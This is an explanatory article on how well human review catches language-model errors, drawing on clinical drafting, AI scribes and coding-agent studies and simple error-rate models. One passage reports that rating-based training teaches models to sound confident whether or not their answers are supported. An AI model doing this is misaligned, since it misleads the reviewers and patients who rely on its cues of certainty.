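# Human review as a safeguard against language-model errors

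## What human review of model output is and why people rely on it

In human review, a person checks a language model's output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write text and computer code, and when connected to other software they can also send messages or approve requests. They make mistakes, and hospitals and government offices often respond to this concern by saying that someone will check the output first. How much people should rely on that check depends on how many errors reviewers find, and on whether they can keep finding them as models improve and produce more.

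Replies to patients show how review works in practice. Many large health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some now have a model draft the answer. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a university news story about research on such drafts, describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was worried about constant nausea. The model wrote in its draft that the medication might require some adjustment in diet. The physician's reply asked whether she might be pregnant. Everything in the draft could have been true, but it lacked the question a doctor would ask, and the patient had no way of knowing that.

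A clinician who receives such a draft can send it, edit it or discard it. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, the study behind the news story, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) explain that heavy editing uses up the time the draft was supposed to save, while any weak passages the clinician lets through reach the patient. The researchers estimated the editing needed by comparing drafts with expert clinicians' replies to the same messages. On 300 messages, three small models with no special preparation covered about 26% of what the experts wrote, and only about 7% of the drafted content matched anything in the expert's reply. These figures overstate the errors, because two doctors would also answer the same patient differently and much larger models exist.

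Clinicians seem to be selective about using AI-drafted replies in live use. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a system that let staff start from the draft, write from scratch or use their usual reply screen. The study it covers, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), found that draft use among 75 health professionals in New York was 19.4%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies, reports similarly low use in other live pilots, with some editing nearly always done before sending.

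Clinicians still check model-drafted replies to patients, even as the drafts improve. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated the drafts of two hospital-run systems above those of Epic, a maker of medical-records software, on 51 messages from cancer patients. Their advantage was smaller in correctness than in completeness and empathy, and the researchers concluded that a person must still read each reply before it is sent. Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the Dartmouth study, told Dartmouth that he does not foresee a time when the portal answers patients without a clinician editing the reply first.

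### Why the errors are hard to see

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. This training favours likely sentences, which can be false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student guessing on a hard exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune their models to such tests end up with models that guess.

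Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Models therefore learn to sound confident whether or not their answers are well supported, and reviewers lose one of the cues that would reveal that a person was bluffing.

How much of this developers can fix is debatable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of such errors across all possible inputs. On the other side, it cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The proof does not show how often errors occur in any particular use, and a model's internal signal of uncertainty helps reviewers only if they can see it.

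Some errors are invented facts, such as a citation to a paper that does not exist. Others are omissions, like the missing question about pregnancy. A model that acts as well as writes can also take a wrong action. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical system that reads a student's message, categorizes it, sets its priority, drafts a reply and picks the service that should handle it. If the category is wrong, a well-written reply may go to the wrong office.

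### Before, during and after

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for almost any arrangement that involves a person. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, note that it can mean supervising a model's training or supervising a chatbot in use. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort the cases more clearly by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

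In an arrangement called a gate, the process cannot produce its result until a person contributes. A physician who must press "send" is a gate, and so is an official who must sign, even if signing has become routine. With a switch, the process runs by default and the person can stop or alter it. A clinic that sent each drafted reply after ten minutes unless a nurse intervened would have a switch. The two can look identical on a screen, but when staff are too busy to review every draft, a gate delays replies while a switch sends patients messages that no one has checked.

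A clinic could also let every reply go out and have a doctor read fifty of them on Friday. Baum and Laux class such periodic checking as correcting the system's future behaviour, because it comes too late for the replies already sent. To stop an error, the reviewer must be able to step in before the output takes effect. If the clinic held the week's replies until the doctor had read them on Friday, the doctor would catch errors in time.

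Human review, in the strict sense, means that a person checks a model's output before it is used, including when outputs are held and checked in batches. The review step is the point in a process where this happens. Human oversight is a broader legal and organisational term that also covers monitoring, later checks on samples and the power to shut a system down. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require human oversight.

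A person assigned to approve a system's output may not be able to review it properly. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that people may not understand the system, may not see all the steps that matter, or may be too slow, as anyone trying to approve high-frequency trades would be. Similarly, in the University of Kent example, a member of staff sees a summary and the options to approve, edit or refer, but dozens of cases are waiting and approval is the quickest way through the queue. Review is nominal when it exists on paper but the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or power to change the result.

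### What organisations want from a reviewer

The most obvious job of human review is to catch errors. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) gives the example of a credit-scoring system that rejects an adult because someone typed in the wrong age. A human reviewer might notice the mistake from the applicant's photograph, a second source of information that the system lacks.

Rahwan also wants the person there to answer for the outcome. Someone who will bear the consequences of a mistake has a reason to prevent it, and no one has found a way to punish an algorithm. The remaining job is to supply corrections that improve the system, as people do when they mark an email as spam. Clinicians' replies serve the same purpose. Seegmiller and colleagues adapted models by training them on 144,000 past conversations, and the adapted models scored 33% better at drafting than unadapted ones. In *Humans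 in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) add other roles, including protecting the dignity of the people affected and creating friction in the process.

Because one person often does all these jobs, it is easy to miss that one can be done without the others. A doctor who reads fifty replies on Friday can supply excellent corrections, but too late to help a patient who received bad advice on Tuesday. An official who signs without reading has taken responsibility but caught no errors. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) warns that as automation improves, organisations may keep people in the process only to satisfy a rule, and those people may then take the blame for outcomes they barely influenced. The jobs also call for different people. Dinstein and Kim point out that checking accuracy requires someone who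 knows the subject, while checking legal compliance requires someone who knows the rules.

### The argument that review is the ultimate limit

Some writers go further and argue that people can safely give a model only work that they can review. Their argument has the following steps.

1. Language models err, and nobody can tell in advance which outputs will be wrong.
2. In some uses certain errors are intolerable, so a good average is not enough.
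3. Only a competent person can certify that a particular output is right.
4. Therefore consequential use of models can grow no faster than the supply of competent checking.

The fullest statement comes from the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They say the cost of having a machine do a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience and falls slowly if at all. They argue that "human verification bandwidth" therefore limits growth. They think chat, images and short pieces of code were the first products to catch on because a person can check them in seconds.

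*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) expresses a similar claim as a formula. Verifying a task of size *E* takes human effort of at least *c* × *E*, where *c* is positive and shrinks as the person comes to trust the model. With perfect trust, *c* would fall to zero and there would be no minimum effort. But learning how much trust a model deserves takes an amount of experience proportional to *E*, so the work of checking happens earlier instead of disappearing.

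The conclusion is wrong as a forecast, by the economists' own account. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy unverified systems because the firms keep the gains while much of the risk falls on others. The limit applies to safe use, and actual use can exceed it. In an MIT Sloan article, Catalini therefore advises companies to expand automation only as fast as they can trust it.

The first two steps hold up reasonably well for consequential uses. Dinstein and Kim note that a chatbot that helps people find a form hardly needs a reviewer, while one that approves reimbursements may. The claim that only a competent person can certify an output is much more open to objection. In the forum thread *Verifiability is the Limit*, one participant objected that a model might soon be better than a well-trained human at spotting problems, and perhaps already was in some fields. The same participant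 thought accountability would remain a limit, because nobody can sue, fire or imprison a model.

That reply separates two claims that the word "certify" combines. The first is that only a person can tell whether the output is right, which is a claim about ability and could stop being true. The second is that only a person can be held responsible for the output, which is a fact about institutions. If the first stops being true while the second remains true, many people will still sign off on model output, but they won't be able to judge whether it is right.

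Some people see human review as temporary. The blog post *Retire the verify button* describes a proposal to test the whole pipeline once before deployment and then trust all its output until someone changes the pipeline, much as software companies run automatic tests before each release. On this view, the need for human validation drops over a few years. That seems plausible for narrow, repetitive work. It is less convincing for patient messages, because the next message may resemble nothing in the test, and a low error rate across the pipeline is weak evidence that the reply to any one patient is correct.

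Sceptics argue that human review never worked as well as its supporters assumed. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that US policymakers have made human review the default safeguard for AI in government and argues that the assumption behind it needs much closer scrutiny. Ben Green of the University of Michigan, cited by Hindi (2025), says that reviewers often have many cases and little time. He adds that many of the decisions rest on statistical predictions, which people make badly, and asks why people should be any better at evaluating those predictions.

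Green's point is strong for predictions about what a person will do, where the reviewer has no answer to check against. It applies less well to a draft that a doctor can compare with a patient's chart. *For the record*, a review of research on automatic note-taking in medicine, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. That is a large effect, but speech-recognition mistakes are often easy to spot. Omissions are particularly hard to find, according to the same paper, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

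### Three tests of durability

Evidence that human review works today does not show that it will keep working, because the models, the workload and the reviewers will all change. Review is durable if its catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects, stays high under each of these changes.

As a model improves, human reviewers have fewer errors to find and less text to rewrite. Burdick guesses that drafting starts to help substantially when the physician changes less than 30% of the text. But when a model is usually right, reviewers also learn to stop looking for errors. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, calls this learned carelessness. It accompanies automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of one's own judgement.

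Measurement also gets harder as errors become rarer. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) studied how well an auditor can estimate a model's calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. With error rate *ε* and *m* checked examples, the uncertainty of the best possible estimate scales as the cube root of *ε*/*m*. To keep that uncertainty no larger than *ε*, *m* has to grow as 1/*ε*², so a model with a tenth of the errors needs a hundred times as many checked examples.

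The test of volume is whether review still works when there is far more to read. Olsen (2026), in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*, reports research that found messages written by patients rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. Models can also add to the amount of text to review. The New York system drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that received no reply. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) shows formally that if reviewing hours stay fixed, the share of output that anyone checks must eventually fall.

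Years of relying on a model may also weaken reviewers' own skills. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become expert by doing routine work, so a firm that gives its entry-level tasks to machines also takes away the training its future reviewers need. Stein describes a hiring manager who lets a model summarise and rank the applicants, reads fewer applications each year, and grows less certain what a strong candidate looks like. Neither account measures how fast such skill fades. If it does fade, the loss may go unnoticed for a long time, because the reviewers who would have caught the errors can no longer recognise them.

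## How many errors a review step removes

Reviewers correct some of the wrong outputs they see, but they also change some correct outputs to wrong ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a way to test software that reads invoices and bank statements. It asks firms to record both kinds of change, along with the errors that reviewers accept and the cases they pass to someone else. Other designs leave out reviewers' mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), for example, assumes for simplicity that every reviewer's answer is correct.

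Three rates are enough for a first estimate: the model's error rate *e*, the reviewer's catch rate *c*, and the false-correction rate *f*, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. The share still wrong after review, the residual error, is then:

residual error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the errors the reviewer misses and the second counts the ones the reviewer adds.

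Suppose a clinic's model drafts 1,000 replies to patients and gets 10% of them wrong. A reviewer fixes 60% of the wrong drafts but introduces errors into 2% of the correct ones. The reviewer fixes 60 of the 100 wrong drafts, leaves 40, and spoils 18 of the 900 correct ones, so patients receive 58 wrong replies instead of 100. If the clinic switches to a model that gets 2% of replies wrong, the same reviewer fixes 12 of the 20 wrong drafts, leaves 8, and spoils about 20 of the 980 correct ones. Patients then receive about 28 wrong replies, compared with 20 without review.

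| Model's error rate | Wrong before review | Caught | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 3.2% | 32 | 19 | 19 | 32 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

### The break-even point

Review stops lowering the error count when the reviewer spoils as many outputs as they fix, which happens when *ec* = (1 − *e*)*f*. Solving for *e* gives a break-even error rate of *f*/(*c* + *f*). For this reviewer it is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%.

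With a better model, an equally skilled reviewer has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct drafts to spoil. As the model's error rate *e* approaches zero, the error rate after review approaches *f*, the share of correct drafts the reviewer spoils. A reviewer who spoils 2% of correct drafts will therefore leave about 2% of replies wrong even when the model is nearly perfect.

When the model is accurate, a reviewer therefore helps more by spoiling fewer correct drafts than by catching more errors. If the reviewer caught every error but still spoiled 2% of correct drafts, the break-even point would fall only to 2.0%. Halving the false-correction rate to 1%, with the catch rate still at 60%, would lower it to 1.6%.

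The same thing happens when models check answers. According to *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), when models revise their own work and most first answers are right, a small rate of harmful changes can cancel a much larger rate of repairs. In the experiments of *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), the AI reviewer that detected the most errors did not significantly improve accuracy, and it rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. Those rejections did little damage, because in 15 of 18 cases the model that had written the answer returned it unchanged, and in the other three it switched to a wrong one. So *f* can be much smaller than the share of correct outputs that a reviewer objects to. For example, a clinician who rewords a correct reply usually leaves it correct.

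A catch rate of 60% is illustrative, but not overly pessimistic. Slides by Sandia National Laboratories (2014) report that error rates of 20% to 30% are common in research on visual inspection going back to the 1950s. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of the 51 cases where its suggestion was wrong, so they caught at most 43% of its errors. Some of those misses had little to do with seeing the suggestion, since physicians who never saw it made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 cases.

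The calculation also assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way with both models, which is probably too generous. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the catch rate fell to 40%, the break-even point would rise to 4.8%. A reviewer who trusts the model more might also edit less, which would lower *f*. If the reviewer approves everything, the catch rate and the false-correction rate are both zero, and the review delays the output without removing any errors.

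### When a check is worth the time

Reducing errors is not enough to justify a check, because the reviewer could be doing something else. If each error costs *L* and each check costs *k*, checking pays when:

(*ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*) × *L* > *k*

The part in brackets is the number of errors that review removes per item. With the clinic's first model it is 0.042, so a five-minute check saves time overall if a wrong reply takes more than about two hours to deal with. At a 5% error rate it is 0.011, and the threshold rises to about seven and a half hours. At the break-even point it is zero, so the check never saves time, provided the reviewer's mistakes take as long to deal with as the model's.

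Factories faced this choice long before language models. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains a rule from the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming that compares the cost of inspecting a part with the cost of letting a defective one through. Under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect every part or none. That makes sense when all the parts carry the same risk. If a firm can tell which outputs are riskier, it can send only those to a person, and Lonkar derives such a rule for financial documents.

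The formula treats a check as either done or not done, but reviewers also decide how long to look. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises quickly at first and then levels off. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, and wastes 600 minutes if it escapes review. Checking saves time on average only if the model's error rate exceeds 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

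Above that threshold, a worker in Lijo's model who knows the language model's error rate keeps checking until the remaining risk falls to 0.85%. A better language model lets the worker stop sooner, but the finished work contains just as many errors. The work becomes more accurate only once the language model is good enough that the worker stops checking entirely. To be 95% confident that the language model has reached that point, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

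Lijo assumes that repairs always succeed (*f* = 0) and reports no new data on human reviewers. The threshold is also too low for a busy office. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the delay to other work while the reviewer reads, which raises the risk level at which a check is worthwhile.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Lonkar contrasts a wrong letter in a paragraph of a financial report with a payment of 1,250.00 that the software reads as 12,500.00. Review can therefore be worth having even when it increases the number of errors.

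The clinic's better model makes 20 errors in 1,000 replies. If two of them are dangerous, such as a wrong dose, and each does 100 times as much harm as a minor slip, the total harm without review is 218 units, with 200 from the dangerous errors and 18 from the rest. The reviewer catches 60% of each kind and adds about 20 minor slips. This raises the number of errors to about 28 but reduces the harm to about 107 units, because on average only 0.8 of a dangerous error remains.

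This depends on the reviewer's own mistakes being minor. If just one of the 20 spoiled replies contained a dangerous error, the total would be about 206 units and the benefit would almost disappear. A clinic would therefore need to know both how many mistakes its reviewers make and how serious they are.

### Adding a second reviewer

An obvious response to missed errors is to have someone else check too. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But some errors are hard for everyone, and people with the same training may overlook the same things. If the misses have a correlation of *ρ* and each reviewer misses a share *m*, the share that both miss is:

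*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, the share that both miss is 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.24, or about 26%. The second reviewer costs as much as the first but reduces the share of missed errors only from 40% to 26%.

A correlation of that size is plausible. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and a model, and 0.60 between those of two models. Neither figure is for two human reviewers, so the example shows only how much the overlap matters.

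A second reviewer can also spoil good outputs. With the clinic's first model, one reviewer leaves 58 errors per 1,000 replies. A second, working independently on what the first has approved, reduces that to 42, and a third to 36. More reviewers never bring the number below 32, the break-even rate. With the better model, errors rise towards 32, from 20 to 28 and then to about 30.

The clinic could instead require both reviewers to agree before anyone changes a draft. If they judge independently, they will catch only 36% of errors but spoil 0.04% of correct drafts. With the better model, that leaves 13 errors, compared with 20 without review and 28 with one reviewer. The gain is smaller if the reviewers tend to make the same false corrections.

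### Better than the model, or better than the person

Whether review counts as successful depends on what it is compared with. After an experiment with heart-sound recordings, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) proposed two possible standards in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone.

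The first standard is the same as the break-even condition, and it applies when an organisation could let the model work alone. The second applies when a person will make the decision anyway and the organisation must decide whether to show them the model's answer.

People who review a language model's suggestions can be more accurate than people working without them, but much less accurate than the model alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 clinicians difficult written cases of kidney disease. Clinicians without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for those who saw suggestions from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

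The clinicians lost much of that difference by rejecting good advice. In 178 cases their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but their final answer was correct in only 85. If their final answers are treated as a review of GPT-5's, they replaced at least a quarter of its correct answers with wrong ones. That false-correction rate is much higher than the 2% in the clinic example, though these clinicians were making their own diagnoses rather than checking a draft.

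A study of ear disease lets us estimate both of the reviewers' rates, although its AI was an image classifier, not a language model. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians diagnosed 100 images unaided and then, three months later, with the AI's answers. Their accuracy figures imply about 467 errors in 1,300 readings without the AI and 129 with it. If the clinicians had copied the AI every time, they would have made 65 errors.

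When these clinicians had first disagreed with the AI and then rejected its answer, they were right in 31.7% of 104 cases. They therefore caught at least 33 of its 65 errors, about half, and wrongly rejected at least 8% of its correct answers. Such reviewers break even when the AI's error rate is between 9% and 13%, and this AI's was 5%. However, the test was artificial because the clinicians saw only still images, typically spent three seconds on each, and could not examine the patient.

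### What the experiments show on average

The best-known summary of such experiments is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

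On average, people with AI did better by 0.64 than people without it, but worse by 0.23 than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The average includes both gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

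In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Since the AI's error rate was 27% on both tasks, the gap between 69% and 90% must come from how often reviewers caught its errors and how often they changed its correct answers to wrong ones. To reach 90%, the bird identifiers must have caught at least 63% of the AI's errors.

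This suggests that review may lose value as models improve, since more tasks will move into the group where the AI is better. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because it compares different experiments rather than following the same reviewers over time. The results also varied enormously, and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. In the few that involved creating something, such as text or images, the combination did slightly better than either alone, by 0.19, but the difference could have been due to chance.

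Most of these experiments predate today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They used AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers, and covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination was worse than the better of the two by 0.35, or by 0.20 after the researchers removed outlying experiments. The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, they found the same pattern as in 2024, in almost entirely different studies.

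Research in medicine suggests the same, but there is less of it. An analysis of 52 clinical studies found that AI helped clinicians, but that the two together rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Its abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a post on a health-information forum. For language models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies. Two of them measured diagnostic accuracy, and their combined results were compatible with anything from a large loss to a very large gain in accuracy.

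These averages mostly describe people who make the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Pooling separate opinions may work better. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and AI made different mistakes. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and the AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although the researchers cannot tell whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

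## What it takes to check different kinds of output

Language models often produce letters, summaries and computer code, which take longer to check than the multiple-choice answers in most of those experiments. Checking some kinds of output takes much more time and effort than checking others, and it can take more than doing the work without a model.

Suppose a letter takes ten minutes to write and three to check. If one draft in five is so poor that the reviewer has to start again, each letter takes 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 minutes on average, half the time it takes to write one. If checking took nine minutes, the average would be 11 minutes, and writing the letters without the model would be faster. A reviewer in that position can still save time by checking less carefully, and it may be a while before anyone notices.

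### Citations and summaries

To check a citation, a reviewer has to find out whether the source exists, which usually takes a quick search, and whether it supports the claim, which means reading the relevant part. The search is enough to catch an invented source, such as the non-existent court cases that some lawyers have cited. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of how people oversee AI. One of them found that an article cited by an AI system did not exist, and said this "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things. A reviewer gets no such warning when the article exists but doesn't support the claim. Reading it takes as long as it would have without the model, so the model saves only the work of finding it.

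A reviewer can check each statement in a summary against the source. But to find out whether the summary omits anything important, they have to read the whole source, which is much of the work of summarising it. The exception is a reviewer who already knows the source well, such as a doctor checking notes of a visit that has just ended.

### Notes of a doctor's visit

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which record a consultation, turn the speech into text and have a language model write the note. In a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used one for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18% of the rated notes left out something the physician would have included. Invented information appeared in 11.5%, and 9.3% contained something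 from the visit that was misattributed or included by accident. Most errors were minor, but 5.3% of the rated notes had one that the physician thought could do serious harm if left uncorrected.

One note wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes. Another left out what the patient had said about weight loss and fatigue. A physician can catch the first error by reading the note, but nothing in the second note shows that something is missing. To catch the omission, the physician has to remember the conversation or replay the recording, which takes 15 minutes for a 15-minute visit. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, so they can't have been replaying whole visits. The 18% figure may also be too low, since physicians could not report omissions they had forgotten.

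Omissions are more common than inventions, but each invention is more likely to be dangerous. *For the record* reports inventions in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions for 3.45% of transcript sentences. 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. In one direct comparison with clinicians, the AI omitted less but invented more.

It is hard to tell from editing records how carefully physicians check these notes. In the Davis pilot, according to the scribe's vendor, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words across 960 notes and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Some physicians changed less than 2% on average and one changed 69%. An unedited note may have gone unread, but the physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the notes they rated, so careful readers would also leave many notes unedited.

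The strongest evidence that reviewing notes works comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reported the fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% mentioned earlier. It covered 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

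| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Such errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages are shares of notes. On balance, transcriptionists removed 91% of the errors, and physicians removed about half of the rest. Physicians aren't necessarily worse at finding errors, because the ones that got past a transcriptionist were probably harder to spot. But some physicians seem to have barely checked the notes. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with a conspicuous blank for the physician to fill in, and 16 signed notes still contained these blanks. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

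An AI scribe's draft usually goes straight to the physician, so the 7.8% is a poor guide to how well physicians catch a scribe's errors. The comparison with a recording also left out anything the doctor forgot to dictate. And many speech-recognition errors are obvious nonsense, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial", although one physician signed a note that said "grown mass" instead of "groin mass".

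Users interviewed for AHRQ's *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, a project of a US health-research agency, estimated that correcting dictated notes took one to three minutes per patient. The average dictation in the 2016 notes lasted nearly six minutes, so checking the text took less time than dictating it again would have.

### Replies to patients

Checking a drafted reply means deciding what to keep, what to delete and what to add. In the Dartmouth analysis, Seegmiller and colleagues estimated this work by having another model compare each draft with the clinician's own reply, rather than asking anyone to edit the draft. Anything in the draft without a match in the clinician's reply counted as a deletion, and anything in the reply that the draft lacked counted as an addition.

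If *P* is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply and *R* is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers, the score is:

*F* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

The researchers treat *F* as the share of editing that the draft saves. The best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, scored 0.26. A small model they trained themselves scored 0.25. One clinician's reply, used as the draft for another, scored 0.24.

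So the best drafts were about as close to a clinician's reply as another clinician's would have been. The score may also understate how much editing the drafts save, because a clinician might send a draft unchanged even if they would have written it differently.

The university's news story reported that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would spend writing replies, but the study did not time anyone, and Dartmouth lists actual editing time as future work. Burdick, the family physician on the team, said colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but that rewriting 75% of a draft might take longer than starting afresh. The New York study described earlier, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, found that drafts cut the turnaround time of messages by 6.76% while slightly increasing the number of steps.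 Turnaround includes the time a message spends waiting, so it doesn't measure working time either.

The Dartmouth analysis is more informative about the kind of editing drafts need. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special preparation did so in 2%. The models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. A clinician can easily delete an unwanted assessment, but to notice a missing question, they have to think about the patient's message as if there were no draft, which is a large part of the work of answering it.

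### Code that passes its tests

A reviewer can run code, which isn't possible with a letter. A test runs the code on an example and compares the result with the right answer. Passing shows only that the code works on that example, so the reviewer also needs to read the code and try unusual inputs that might break it. A formal proof can cover every input, but most code doesn't have one. An error that no test, warning or visible failure reveals is called a silent defect.

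After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment on silent defects with 36 people who could program in Python. Each did six short tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third. Participants could submit their work only once it passed automatic checks. The researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functions, and code with silent defects passed them. In one task, code meant to add up a member's charges ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

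Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The overall catch rate was 39%, well below the 60% in the clinic example. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but comparing them with the silent defect is a little unfair because a failed check also stopped participants from moving on.

The catch rate for silent defects ranged from 75% for the missing refunds to 8% for a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. It also rose with skill, from 16.7% among beginners to 39.1% among intermediate programmers and 57.1% among advanced ones, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

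In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they caught.

The researchers also traced what people did in each task, which shows where checking broke down in the 43 failures:

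| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A test for a plausible problem that was not the defect | 5 |
| A test that exposed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In most failures, people checked something but hadn't worked out what might be wrong. Some just asked the agent to check its own code. The rate of extra checks was about 91% in both rounds, but in the second round participants aimed their checks better and recognised the defect in 54.3% of tasks, up from 30.6%. They had seen their first-round results by then, and one participant said this suggested there might be a trap. Programmers at work may never find out which defects they missed, so they may not improve in the same way.

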